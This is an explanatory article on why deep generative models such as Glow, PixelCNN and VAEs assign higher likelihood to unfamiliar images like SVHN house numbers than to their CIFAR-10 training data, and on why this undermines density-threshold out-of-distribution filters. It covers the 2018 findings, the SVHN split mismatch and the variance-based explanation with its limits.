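# Why deep generative models assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data

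## Density models and the plan to reject improbable inputs

A density model is a statistical model that learns from examples to assign a probability, or a probability density, to every possible input. One trained on photographs, for instance, can assign a value to any image. Since the 1990s researchers have hoped to use density models as a safety filter for other machine-learning systems, which would decline to act on inputs rated too improbable. In 2018 several groups found that density models built from deep neural networks often rate unrelated images as more probable than the kind of image they were trained on. This effect, called likelihood inversion, undermined the filter, and researchers still dispute its causes.

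Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source.

### Why classifiers are confidently wrong

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns one raw score per class into probabilities that sum to one. They sum to one for every input, including an input that belongs to none of the classes. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, traces this to Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a class as

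P(class | x) = p(x | class) · P(class) / p(x).

Dividing by p(x), the overall density of the input, makes the outputs sum to one, but it also removes any information about how unusual the input is.

A classifier can be almost certain about an input far from anything in its training data. Suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on +1 and −1, both with standard deviation 1. Bishop's formula then gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). At x = 1 that is 0.88. At x = 10 it is within about two parts in a billion of 1, although 10 lies nine standard deviations from the nearer centre and no realistic training set would contain such a value. This probability is correct given that x belongs to one of the two classes, so the training is not at fault.

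The usual safeguard, which Bishop calls the reject option, is to send an input to a human expert if its highest class probability falls below a threshold. This rejects inputs near x = 0, where the classes overlap, but accepts x = 10.

Real networks behave in a similar way. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top class probability averaged 91%. A classifier of small colour photographs averaged 77% on noise. The 91% was badly misleading as a measure of confidence, but real digits tended to score even higher, so the probabilities still helped separate digits from noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more abnormal than a random in-distribution one. An AUROC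 of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value is worse. For noise against digits, the AUROC was 0.90.

### Bishop's threshold

The obvious fix is to estimate the density of the input, which the classifier divides out. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop noted that companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine operation. He identified novel inputs as an important source of error and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits him with the rule that later work adopted, a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. An engineer fits a density model to the training inputs, without their labels, and picks a cut-off. The system refuses to classify any new input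 whose density is below the cut-off, because the classifier probably saw too few examples in that region to be trusted. In the example with two bell curves, the density is about 0.23 at x = 1 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at x = 10, so almost any cut-off would accept the first input and reject the second.

This rule is more than a heuristic. Under one assumption it is the best possible test, and the proof is short. Let p(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs, u(x) the density of anomalies, and α the share of inputs that are anomalies. By Bayes' theorem the probability that a given x is an anomaly is

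1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · p(x)/u(x)).

This expression depends on the input only through the likelihood ratio u(x)/p(x), and the probability rises with the ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, putting a threshold on this ratio catches the most anomalies of any test with the same false-alarm rate. Since that holds at every false-alarm rate, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. Zhang and Wischik (2022) set out both arguments in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* and note the practical difficulty that u is unknown. Bishop suggested treating u as a constant, so that anomalies could appear anywhere with equal density. Ranking inputs by the ratio is then the same as ranking them by how low p(x) is.

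*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, showing that the true density ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier separating in-distribution data from uniform noise would. An introductory text, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), still describes density estimation as the best OOD detector in theory and says the obstacle is that densities are hard to estimate.

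The theory depends heavily on its assumption, though. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that density alone is the optimal score only if any two inputs with the same p also have the same u. A uniform u meets this condition, but whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. In raw pixel space, a draw from the uniform distribution is television static, with every pixel an independent random colour. The guarantee therefore covers telling photographs from static, but not telling photographs of animals from photographs of something else, which is closer to what a deployed system would face.

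### Densities, probabilities and how to measure them

A density is probability per unit of volume, so unlike a probability, it can exceed one. For example, a variable distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval. The probability of a region is the integral of the density over it, and any single point has probability zero. So a high density at one image does not imply that images like it are common, because that also depends on the volume those images occupy.

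Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many density models are continuous. Such a model could raise its score without limit by placing ever narrower spikes of density on the whole numbers. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain the standard remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before training. They show that the model's average log-density on the noisy images can never exceed the average log-probability it assigns to the original images, where an image's probability is the integral of the density over the unit cube of its possible noisy versions.

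Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability or density that a model assigns to an input. Researchers use logarithms because the raw values for an image are far too small or too large to work with. Statisticians usually reserve "likelihood" for the data to which they fit a model. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, however, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) use "log-likelihood" for any input, whether or not it resembles the training data, as does most work on the subject.

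Papers on images mostly report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means the model assigns the image a higher probability. The unit comes from data compression, where the negative base-2 log-probability of an image is the number of bits an ideal lossless code based on the model would use to store it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 256 levels of each value scores 8 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a modest network that scored 3.46 on ordinary photographs of this size, or about 10,600 bits per image instead of 24,576. Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to large differences in probability. A reduction of 0.01 makes an image of this size nearly two billion times more probable.

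Entropy is the average negative log-probability of draws from a distribution, and so a measure of how varied they are. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit; a coin that always lands heads has none. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how badly one distribution describes data drawn from another. For data from p and a model q it is the average, over draws from p, of log p(x) − log q(x). It is zero only if the two match. Rearranging the definition gives

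average of −log q(x) = entropy of p + KL divergence from p to q.

Engineers train density models by maximum likelihood, adjusting q to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training data. The entropy of the data does not depend on q, so this is the same as minimising the KL divergence.

This objective is lopsided in a way that matters for anomaly detection. The penalty is enormous if q gives almost no probability to a real training example, whereas giving a good deal of probability to regions without data only leaves slightly less for the data. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single round bell curve to data that form separate clusters. Minimising the KL divergence produced a wide curve that covered all the clusters and the empty space between them. Two other training criteria produced a narrow curve that covered only one cluster.

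### Three families of density model

An autoregressive model puts the values of an input in a fixed order and predicts each from the ones before it. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a likelihood for the whole:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The log-likelihood is then exactly the sum of the logarithms of the predictions. PixelCNN, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies this to images. It is a convolutional network (one that slides the same small filters across the picture) with its connections restricted so that each pixel's prediction depends only on pixels above it and to its left. For each value, the network outputs a probability for each of the 256 levels. Because these are probabilities rather than densities, this form of PixelCNN avoids the problem of density spikes.

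A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that maps each input x to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension. The designer fixes a simple density π for z, usually a standard bell curve in every direction. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x:

log p(x) = log π(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a tiny volume around x. Where f expands space, it maps a small patch of inputs to a larger region of z, which holds more probability, so the density of x goes up. For a general function on thousands of dimensions, the determinant would take too much computation. Flows avoid this with coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the input into two halves, copies one half unchanged, and also feeds it into two networks, whose outputs set the scaling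 and shift applied to the other half. The step is easy to undo because the copied half can be fed into the same networks again, and the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scaling factors. A flow stacks many such layers and shuffles the values between them. Glow, the flow that Nalisnick and colleagues studied most closely, replaces the shuffle with a learned mixing of the colour channels.

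The variational autoencoder, or VAE, assumes that each input arises from hidden variables z. One network, the decoder, describes how inputs follow from z, and the likelihood of x is an average over every value that z could have taken: p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz. This integral has no practical exact solution. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z | x) over the hidden variables that might have produced x, and the model trains on a lower bound:

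log p(x) ≥ average over q of log p(x | z) − KL divergence from q(z | x) to p(z).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x, and the second penalises hidden codes z that are far from the model's prior. The bound is lower than the true log-likelihood by exactly the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution over z to the true distribution of z given x. A low score from a VAE can therefore mean either an improbable input or a poor encoder, an ambiguity that flows and autoregressive models do not have.

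### The image collections

Most of the experiments use a few public datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. FashionMNIST has the same format but shows items of clothing. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles, such as dogs, horses and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour images of the same size, cropped from photographs of house numbers. CelebA contains images of celebrities' faces, which researchers usually shrink to suit their models.

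Researchers usually pair CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and FashionMNIST with MNIST, because the images in each pair are the same size. A density model trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, can therefore score SVHN images directly, and a FashionMNIST model can do the same for MNIST. The pairs looked like an easy test because no person would confuse the two datasets in either one.

### How the plan stood in 2017

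By 2017, PixelCNN and the newer flows could compute exact likelihoods for whole colour images, which seemed to be what the plan to reject improbable inputs had lacked. The need for such a filter had also become more pressing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, covers distributional shift, in which a model trained on one distribution meets another. It calls for models that often perform well on the new distribution and for ways to tell when they are performing badly. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, for example, did very poorly on noisy ones while often remaining highly confident. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no person checks it. The agenda also warns that a safety check that relies on a trained model, such as a vision system that decides whether a route is clear, can fail silently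 in the same unfamiliar conditions.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses generative models as one approach among several and does not recommend density thresholds as the answer. It says one advantage of generative models is that their assumptions are often easier to test. But it also says they are more fragile than ordinary classifiers when the model family does not contain the true distribution, citing many poor results from semi-supervised learning, where a system has labels for only some of its data.

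Nalisnick and colleagues cite a December 2017 panel discussion as a recent proposal of Bishop's idea. NeurIPS's *Panel* (2017) lists David Blei, Zoubin Ghahramani, Katherine Heller, Tim Salimans and Max Welling as members, with Matthew Hoffman, at a workshop on approximate Bayesian inference. "Proposal" may be a little strong, since according to an attendee's conference diary, *NIPS 2017*, Ghahramani asked whether classifiers ought to have "some notion of p(x)", because a chicken shown to an MNIST classifier is neither a 1 nor a 7. A panellist at another workshop that week also thought learning p(x) was a great idea, but said that good generative models are hard to build and their densities hard to evaluate, according to notes in Vodrahalli's *NIPS 2017 Workshop* (2017).

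Theis and colleagues had already given a reason for caution by showing that a model can do very well on either likelihood or sample quality and very badly on the other. A model that stores plausible images and adds imperceptible noise to them produces excellent samples but assigns very low likelihood to new data. For the opposite case, they mix a good density model p with a useless one q, such as white noise, and draw from p only 1% of the time, so almost every sample is noise. The mixture's density at any image x is still at least 0.01 · p(x), so the log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. This is small compared with the gaps between competing models on CIFAR-10, which can be thousands of nats.

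The same arithmetic applies if q is a good model of house numbers instead of noise and p is a good model of CIFAR-10. The mixture scores almost as well as p on CIFAR-10, and it gives every house number a log-likelihood within about 0.01 of q's. A model can therefore have an excellent average likelihood on familiar data while treating unfamiliar data in almost any way. Theis and colleagues advised evaluating generative models directly on their intended application. Nalisnick and colleagues knew of no study before 2018 that had done so for deep generative models and OOD inputs.

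## The 2018 finding that unfamiliar images score higher

Between September and December 2018, four groups published tests of density thresholds on images. All four found that the thresholds missed unfamiliar images that a person would spot at once, and three traced the failure to likelihood inversion on particular pairs of datasets.

### Four papers in four months

*Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, September 2018) compared a wide range of OOD detectors under stricter rules than usual. Earlier studies often tuned a detector on the same kind of outlier they later tested it on. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little tuned each detector's threshold on one set of outliers and tested it on another.

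One of the detectors applied a threshold to the log-likelihood from PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN. Over 308 trials its average accuracy was "surprisingly low", and in some settings it did worse than random guessing. Half the test images in each trial were outliers, so an accuracy below one half means the detector rejected a larger share of familiar images than of unfamiliar ones. Poor training does not explain this, since the model reached 2.98 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.92 that the creators of PixelCNN++ had reported. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that the model's estimates were reliable only near the training data. They mostly reported averages over many combinations of datasets, from which the results for any single pair cannot be recovered. Their collection did not include SVHN.

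In early October, Choi and Jang (2018) reported the pair of datasets that became the standard example in *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection*. They trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10 photographs and used its log-likelihood to detect SVHN house numbers. The AUROC was 0.075, so a random photograph had a higher likelihood than a random house number only 7.5% of the time. A VAE trained on FashionMNIST scored 0.404 against MNIST, also worse than guessing.

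The same Glow model failed on only some kinds of unfamiliar images. It scored 0.938 against scaled-down photographs from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, and a perfect 1.0 against random noise, but only 0.506, about chance, against CIFAR-10 images turned upside down. Choi and Jang regarded the high scores for house numbers as errors of the density model, like the mistakes classifiers make on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed using an ensemble of models to address them.

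Nalisnick and colleagues posted their paper later the same month. They credited Choi and Jang with finding the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result independently, but their study covered more types of model and focused on how the effect arises.

In December 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found the inversion in PixelCNN++ (*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*). Trained on CIFAR-10, the model had an AUROC of 0.158 against SVHN. A threshold that flagged 95% of the SVHN house numbers as abnormal would also have flagged 98.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was about 0.75 against two collections of scene photographs and 0.524 against CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has different classes. It was 0.442, slightly worse than guessing, against noise in which every value takes one of two levels at random. They raised the SVHN AUROC to 0.758 by also training the model on a separate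 set of outliers.

### The gap in bits

Nalisnick and colleagues used a smaller version of Glow that fit on one graphics processor, with 8 steps at each of its three levels instead of the original 32. It scored 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, only slightly worse than the full-size model's 3.35. They then computed the likelihood of images from a second dataset of the same size, expecting it to be lower.

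| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from another dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| An image of one constant value | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

All values are in bits per dimension, so lower means more probable. The CIFAR-10 model gave house numbers a better score than both its test images and its training images. The training images averaged 3.386.

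The difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image. A house number image takes roughly 7,340 bits, while a CIFAR-10 test image takes 10,640. The average gap corresponds to a probability ratio of about 10⁹⁹⁴. For FashionMNIST images, which have only 784 values, the gap is about 880 bits.

For comparison, a Glow model trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, or about 6,320 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model had no house numbers in its training data, yet it uses only about 16% more bits for these images.

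### Ruling out simpler explanations

A few extreme images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues plotted histograms of the log-likelihoods. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher values than the CIFAR-10 distribution, so a few outliers could not explain SVHN's higher average. Choi and Jang's AUROC of 0.075 supports this, because it depends only on how the images rank and not on how extreme their scores are.

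Real NVP, an older flow than Glow, showed the same effect, as did a PixelCNN and two kinds of VAE, although the gap was perhaps smallest for the PixelCNN. The flows and the PixelCNN compute exact likelihoods, so the VAEs' inexact likelihoods cannot be the cause.

Other datasets gave similar results. A flow trained on CelebA's faces assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, and one trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. There were exceptions. One version of the paper includes a Glow model trained on NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. It scored 1.790 on its own test images and 2.222 on MNIST. Lower scores mean higher likelihood, so this is the order the threshold needs. But the two histograms overlapped considerably, so many digits would still have passed the filter.

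The effect also disappeared when the researchers swapped the datasets. A flow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and a flow trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST. Choi and Jang had seen the same contrast in their VAEs, where the AUROC was 1.0 for a model trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, but 0.404 in the other direction. Unfamiliarity therefore does not raise an image's likelihood. SVHN and MNIST images seem to score well whichever dataset in the pair the model was trained on, which suggests that the cause lies partly in the images themselves.

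Earlier work had noted that generative models often give their highest likelihoods to constant images, and Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this for their flows. A uniform grey square takes about 1,810 bits under the CIFAR-10 model, roughly a sixth of what an average test photograph takes. Random noise scored 15.8 bits per dimension, far worse than the 8 bits it would get from a model that treats all 256 levels as equally probable. A likelihood threshold on this flow would therefore reject random noise, the one case that the theory behind Bishop's rule covers, but accept a blank image.

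The researchers also tested whether the result depended on the flow's random starting values. They trained five flows with different starting values and averaged their likelihoods, and the histogram was nearly identical. To test whether the inversion came from overfitting, which stopping early could avoid, they tracked the scores on both datasets throughout training. SVHN scored higher the whole time.

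### Latent density and volume

By the change-of-variables formula, a flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent term and a volume term. The latent term is the log-density of z = f(x) under the bell curve, and the volume term is the log-determinant of the Jacobian of f.

Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms separately for the CIFAR-10 model. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term was higher for SVHN by enough to reverse the ranking. In the NotMNIST model, which had ranked the datasets correctly, the volume term was almost the same for letters and digits, and the latent term separated them. These results suggested that the volume term was causing SVHN to score higher.

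There was also a theoretical reason to suspect the volume term. Maximum likelihood rewards a flow for expanding space around the training images, which makes z more sensitive to small changes in the input. Designers of neural networks have usually tried to reduce this sensitivity, because small changes are often noise. The volume term can also have more influence when the input is larger. If f never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, the volume term can be as large as D · log L for an input with D values. In a simulation that repeatedly copied a simple two-dimensional dataset to make up to 100 dimensions, the volume term rose with the number of dimensions while the latent term fell.

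A result from Nalisnick and colleagues already counted against this explanation. The published code for Glow limits the scaling factors in its coupling layers to values below one, so these layers can only shrink space. This keeps the volume term from growing in the same way, but the inversion still occurred.

A more decisive test made the volume term the same for every image. The researchers removed the scaling from the coupling layers and left only the shift. Such a layer moves points without expanding or shrinking space, so its log-determinant is zero. Glow's mixing of colour channels does change volume, but it multiplies the channels at every position by the same learned matrix, whatever the image contains. The total volume term is then a constant that depends on the trained weights and not on x, so it cannot affect which of two images scores higher.

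SVHN still had higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images. In this flow, the whole difference must come from the latent term, which had appeared to behave as expected in ordinary Glow. The log-density of a standard normal distribution is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre, so the SVHN images must on average land closer to the centre than the CIFAR-10 images.

In ordinary Glow, the volume term accounts arithmetically for the difference in likelihood. But the inversion also occurs in a flow that cannot use the volume term, and in PixelCNN, whose likelihood has no such term. Nalisnick and colleagues then proposed that the lower variance of SVHN's pixel values caused the inversion.

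### Highly rated images that the models never produce

A flow can also generate images, by drawing a point z from the bell curve and running f backwards. Samples from a flow trained on CIFAR-10 look like rough versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. They do not look like house numbers or plain grey squares, although the model assigns both a far higher density than it assigns to photographs.

The model's distribution ranks house numbers above dogs and trucks, yet samples drawn from that same distribution look right. This is the most puzzling part of the finding, because one might expect a model that had simply learned the wrong distribution to generate the wrong images.

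A rough count shows that the two facts are at least compatible. How often a model generates some kind of image depends on the probability of each such image and on how many there are. There are only about 17 million (2²⁴) images of a single colour. Even if each had a probability of 2⁻¹⁸¹⁰, like the grey square, their combined probability would be about 2⁻¹⁷⁸⁶, so nobody would ever see one in a sample.

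House numbers are much more varied, but a similar estimate applies. The Glow model trained on SVHN encodes them in about 6,320 bits on average, so they are at most roughly as varied as a set of 2⁶³²⁰ equally likely images. The CIFAR-10 model gives a typical house number a probability of about 2⁻⁷³⁴⁰. Multiplying the two gives a combined probability of around 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, so the model would again practically never generate one. CIFAR-10-like images are individually much less probable, at about 2⁻¹⁰⁶⁴⁰ each, but there are so many of them that they make up practically all the samples.

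A model can therefore produce good samples and still assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images. A person who inspected the CIFAR-10 model's samples would find nothing wrong with them, but a threshold on its likelihood would still accept every kind of house number. The counting argument does not explain why the model assigns house numbers such high density, or show whether a better model would lower it.

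### A mismatch within SVHN

Five years later, *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) showed that the official training and test images in one of the datasets, SVHN, come from different distributions. Researchers had assumed that the distributions were the same.

Xiao and colleagues measured the difference between training and test images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which runs two sets of images through a trained classifier and compares the means and covariances of the features it extracts. A distance of zero means that these statistics match. Two random sets of 10,000 SVHN training images were 3.3 apart, while a set of training images and a set of test images were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10 both distances were 5.2, as expected from a random split. When they pooled the SVHN images, shuffled them and split them again, the distance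 between training and test images dropped to 3.3.

The test images generally appear to be simpler. A VAE and a diffusion model trained on the official training set both gave the test images higher likelihood than the training images. After the reshuffle, the training images scored slightly higher, as is normal. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the test set covers only part of the range of the training set and contains a larger share of easy images. The mismatch probably went unnoticed for so long because it hardly affected classifiers, which SVHN is mainly used to test.

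Nalisnick and colleagues had found something similar in NotMNIST, where the test images scored 1.790 bits per dimension and the training images 1.978. They attributed this to the training set being larger and more diverse.

The mismatch matters for any likelihood comparison that uses the official SVHN test images, including those by Nalisnick and colleagues and by Choi and Jang. If those images are unusually easy, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is probably larger than a random sample of house numbers would give, and the AUROC of 0.075 is probably too low. The same applies to the CelebA result. Xiao and colleagues studied models trained on SVHN rather than CIFAR-10, so the size of the correction is unknown.

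The faulty split may also account for part of the contrast between the two directions, because a model trained on SVHN looks better at telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 if the SVHN test images are easy. But the inversion also appears in results that do not involve SVHN, including those for FashionMNIST and MNIST and the higher scores of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under a model trained on ImageNet. The split therefore cannot be its general cause.

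## The first explanation, from variance

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that SVHN's lower pixel variance causes the inversion. They based this on an approximate formula for the likelihood gap between two datasets. For constant-volume flows, in which the volume term is the same for every image, the gap depends mainly on how much the pixel values in each dataset vary.

### Deriving the gap

Let p be the model's density, p* the distribution of the training data and q the distribution of another dataset. Likelihood inversion occurs, on average, if the following gap is positive:

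gap = average over q of log p(x) − average over p* of log p(x).

For a deep flow, log p is too complicated to average by hand. Nalisnick and colleagues replace it with a second-order Taylor expansion, which matches its height, slope and curvature at one chosen image x₀:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀).

The vector g contains the slope of log p with respect to each pixel value. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p and describes its curvature.

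The next step is to average this expression over each dataset and subtract. The first term is the same for both datasets and cancels. The second leaves g multiplied by the difference between the two mean images, which is zero if the means are equal. If x₀ is the shared mean, the third term depends on the data only through the covariance matrix Σ, which has the variance of each pixel value on its diagonal and the covariances between pixel values elsewhere. The result is

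gap ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)],

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single variable, this is half the curvature times the difference in variance. The curvature is negative near a peak of log p, so the dataset with the smaller variance scores higher, because its members stay closer to the peak.

In a flow, H is the curvature of the latent term plus the curvature of the volume term. A constant-volume flow has no curvature in its volume term. If the latent distribution is a bell curve with variance s², the latent term is a constant minus |f(x)|²/(2s²). Nalisnick and colleagues then make two simplifications. They leave the networks that compute the shifts out of the derivatives of f, so that only the mixing of colour channels counts, and they treat the covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores all correlation between pixels. This gives

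gap ≈ (1/2s²) · [α₁²(V₁* − V₁) + α₂²(V₂* − V₂) + α₃²(V₃* − V₃)],

with one term for each colour channel. V* and V are the variances in the training data and the other dataset, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, and each α is a number computed from the trained weights of the mixing layers.

### The result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN

With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the summed variances are:

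| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

The gap is therefore about (1/2s²) · (12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²). Squares cannot be negative, so training can change the size of this expression but not make it negative. Nalisnick and colleagues saw support for this in two experiments, in which the gap stayed fairly constant during training and hardly changed when they averaged five models. The argument works only because SVHN has the lower variance in all three channels. If its variance were higher in one of them, the sign would depend on the weights.

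They add that the latent distribution need not be a bell curve. Any log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards, should give the same sign, and they name the logistic and Laplace distributions as examples. This is right for the logistic density, whose logarithm curves downwards everywhere. But the logarithm of a Laplace density is two straight lines that meet at a sharp peak. Its curvature is zero away from the peak and undefined at it, so the formula does not predict a positive gap for the Laplace distribution.

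Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Zhang and Wischik illustrate the idea with a single variable. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. If unfamiliar data follow a narrower bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, their average log-density under the model is (1 − ε²)/2 higher than that of the training data. Zhang and Wischik argue that the inversion therefore follows from ordinary probability and needs no explanation specific to deep learning.

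"Inside" here refers to the means and variances, and the two datasets need not share any images. Suppose the training values all lie close to −1 or +1, and the unfamiliar values close to −0.5 or +0.5. The unfamiliar values have the same mean and a smaller variance, but the two sets do not overlap, so an accurate density model would give the unfamiliar values almost no density.

### Greying and the ranking of datasets

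If low variance raises likelihood, reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by greying images, moving every pixel value towards the middle value of 128. Moving each value halfway cuts the variance around mid-grey to a quarter. Greying raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, as they had predicted. A greyed photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the likelihood rose without any change in semantic content. Complete greying produces the uniform grey square, which had the best score in their earlier tests.

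Of the datasets they compared, ImageNet has the highest variance, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have less, and SVHN has the least. A flow trained on ImageNet assigns them likelihoods in the reverse order, with SVHN highest. The formula also explains why the effect disappeared when the researchers swapped the datasets. When the model is trained on SVHN, the unfamiliar dataset is CIFAR-10, which has the larger variance, so the predicted gap is negative.

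These results don't isolate the effect of variance, which weakens them as evidence. Greying reduces the overall variance, but it also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels and squeezes the values into fewer levels, either of which could make an image easier to predict. The dataset comparison covers only a few datasets, and those with low variance may also be simpler in other ways.

The formula also predicts only the direction of the gap, because the values of α are left open. A rough size follows from choosing the values that best fit CIFAR-10. Under the simplifications above, the model is just a bell curve with one variance per colour channel, and maximum likelihood would set each variance to the average in the training data. The gap is then

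½ · 1,024 · (12.3/61.9 + 6.5/59.2 + 14.5/68.1) ≈ 267 nats,

or about 385 bits per image. The measured gap was about 3,300 bits. That figure comes from ordinary Glow, so the comparison is loose, but a difference of this size suggests that pixel variance accounts for only a small part of the effect.

### How well the assumptions hold

Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion a crude approximation. They defend the assumption of equal means by pointing out that SVHN's mean pixel values all lie within the range of CIFAR-10's, and that the means differ by less than 38 levels out of 256. But a shift of about 27 levels in the mean would cancel SVHN's average variance advantage, which is about 0.011 per pixel value. Most of the means probably differ by much less than the largest difference, so the assumption may still be adequate overall.

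The local expansion is harder to defend, because it describes log p near the mean image and real photographs are not near it. CIFAR-10 pixel values, for example, have a standard deviation of around 64 levels. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that the expansion amounts to treating the model as a Gaussian, a many-dimensional bell curve with a single peak. Images of dogs, ships and trucks may well form several separate clusters instead.

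They trained a flow on two-dimensional points in two clusters and scored a small cloud of unfamiliar points around the origin. The clusters probably lie symmetrically on either side of the origin. If so, the cloud has the same mean as the training data and a much smaller variance, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for it. But the cloud's average log-likelihood was lower, at −4.87 against −3.25 for the familiar points. With a latent distribution that had two peaks instead of one, the cloud's average fell to −40.11.

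A distribution with two separated peaks is not log-concave, so it falls outside Nalisnick and colleagues' claim. Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the derivation for this case and found that the variance around the overall mean is replaced by the squared distance from the mean image of the nearest cluster. They then trained VAEs and Glow flows on FashionMNIST's trousers and sneakers, with one latent peak for each class. These models gave MNIST digits low likelihood. In the VAE, the digits were also farther from the cluster means than the clothing was, as the revised formula requires.

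However, distance could not be the whole explanation. A Glow model with a single peak, trained only on sneakers, gave the digits an average negative log-likelihood of 1,595, compared with 2,680 for the two-peak model trained on both classes. The sneakers were equally varied in both cases. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that separating the classes in latent space also pushes unfamiliar images out of the high-density regions. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the second peak had only a limited effect on Glow.

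The derivation leaves out the shift networks, which contain most of the parameters in a constant-volume Glow. This weakens another claim by Nalisnick and colleagues, that the inversion would persist in any such model whatever its parameters. With suitable weights, the shift networks could produce large shifts for house numbers and small ones for photographs, which would move the house numbers far from the latent centre and lower their likelihood. The claim therefore holds for the approximation but not for every flow of this type, although ordinary training may never find such weights.

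### Ordinary Glow, PixelCNN and VAEs

In ordinary Glow, the volume term has its own curvature, which could be positive or negative. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their final formula does not apply to flows with scaling, although they use variance to interpret results from such flows.

The calculation for constant-volume flows omits the volume term, which almost entirely determines how images rank by likelihood in ordinary Glow. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by their likelihood under Glow and by each of the two terms separately. They compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the likelihood ranking was 0.9975 for the volume term and 0.588 for the latent term.

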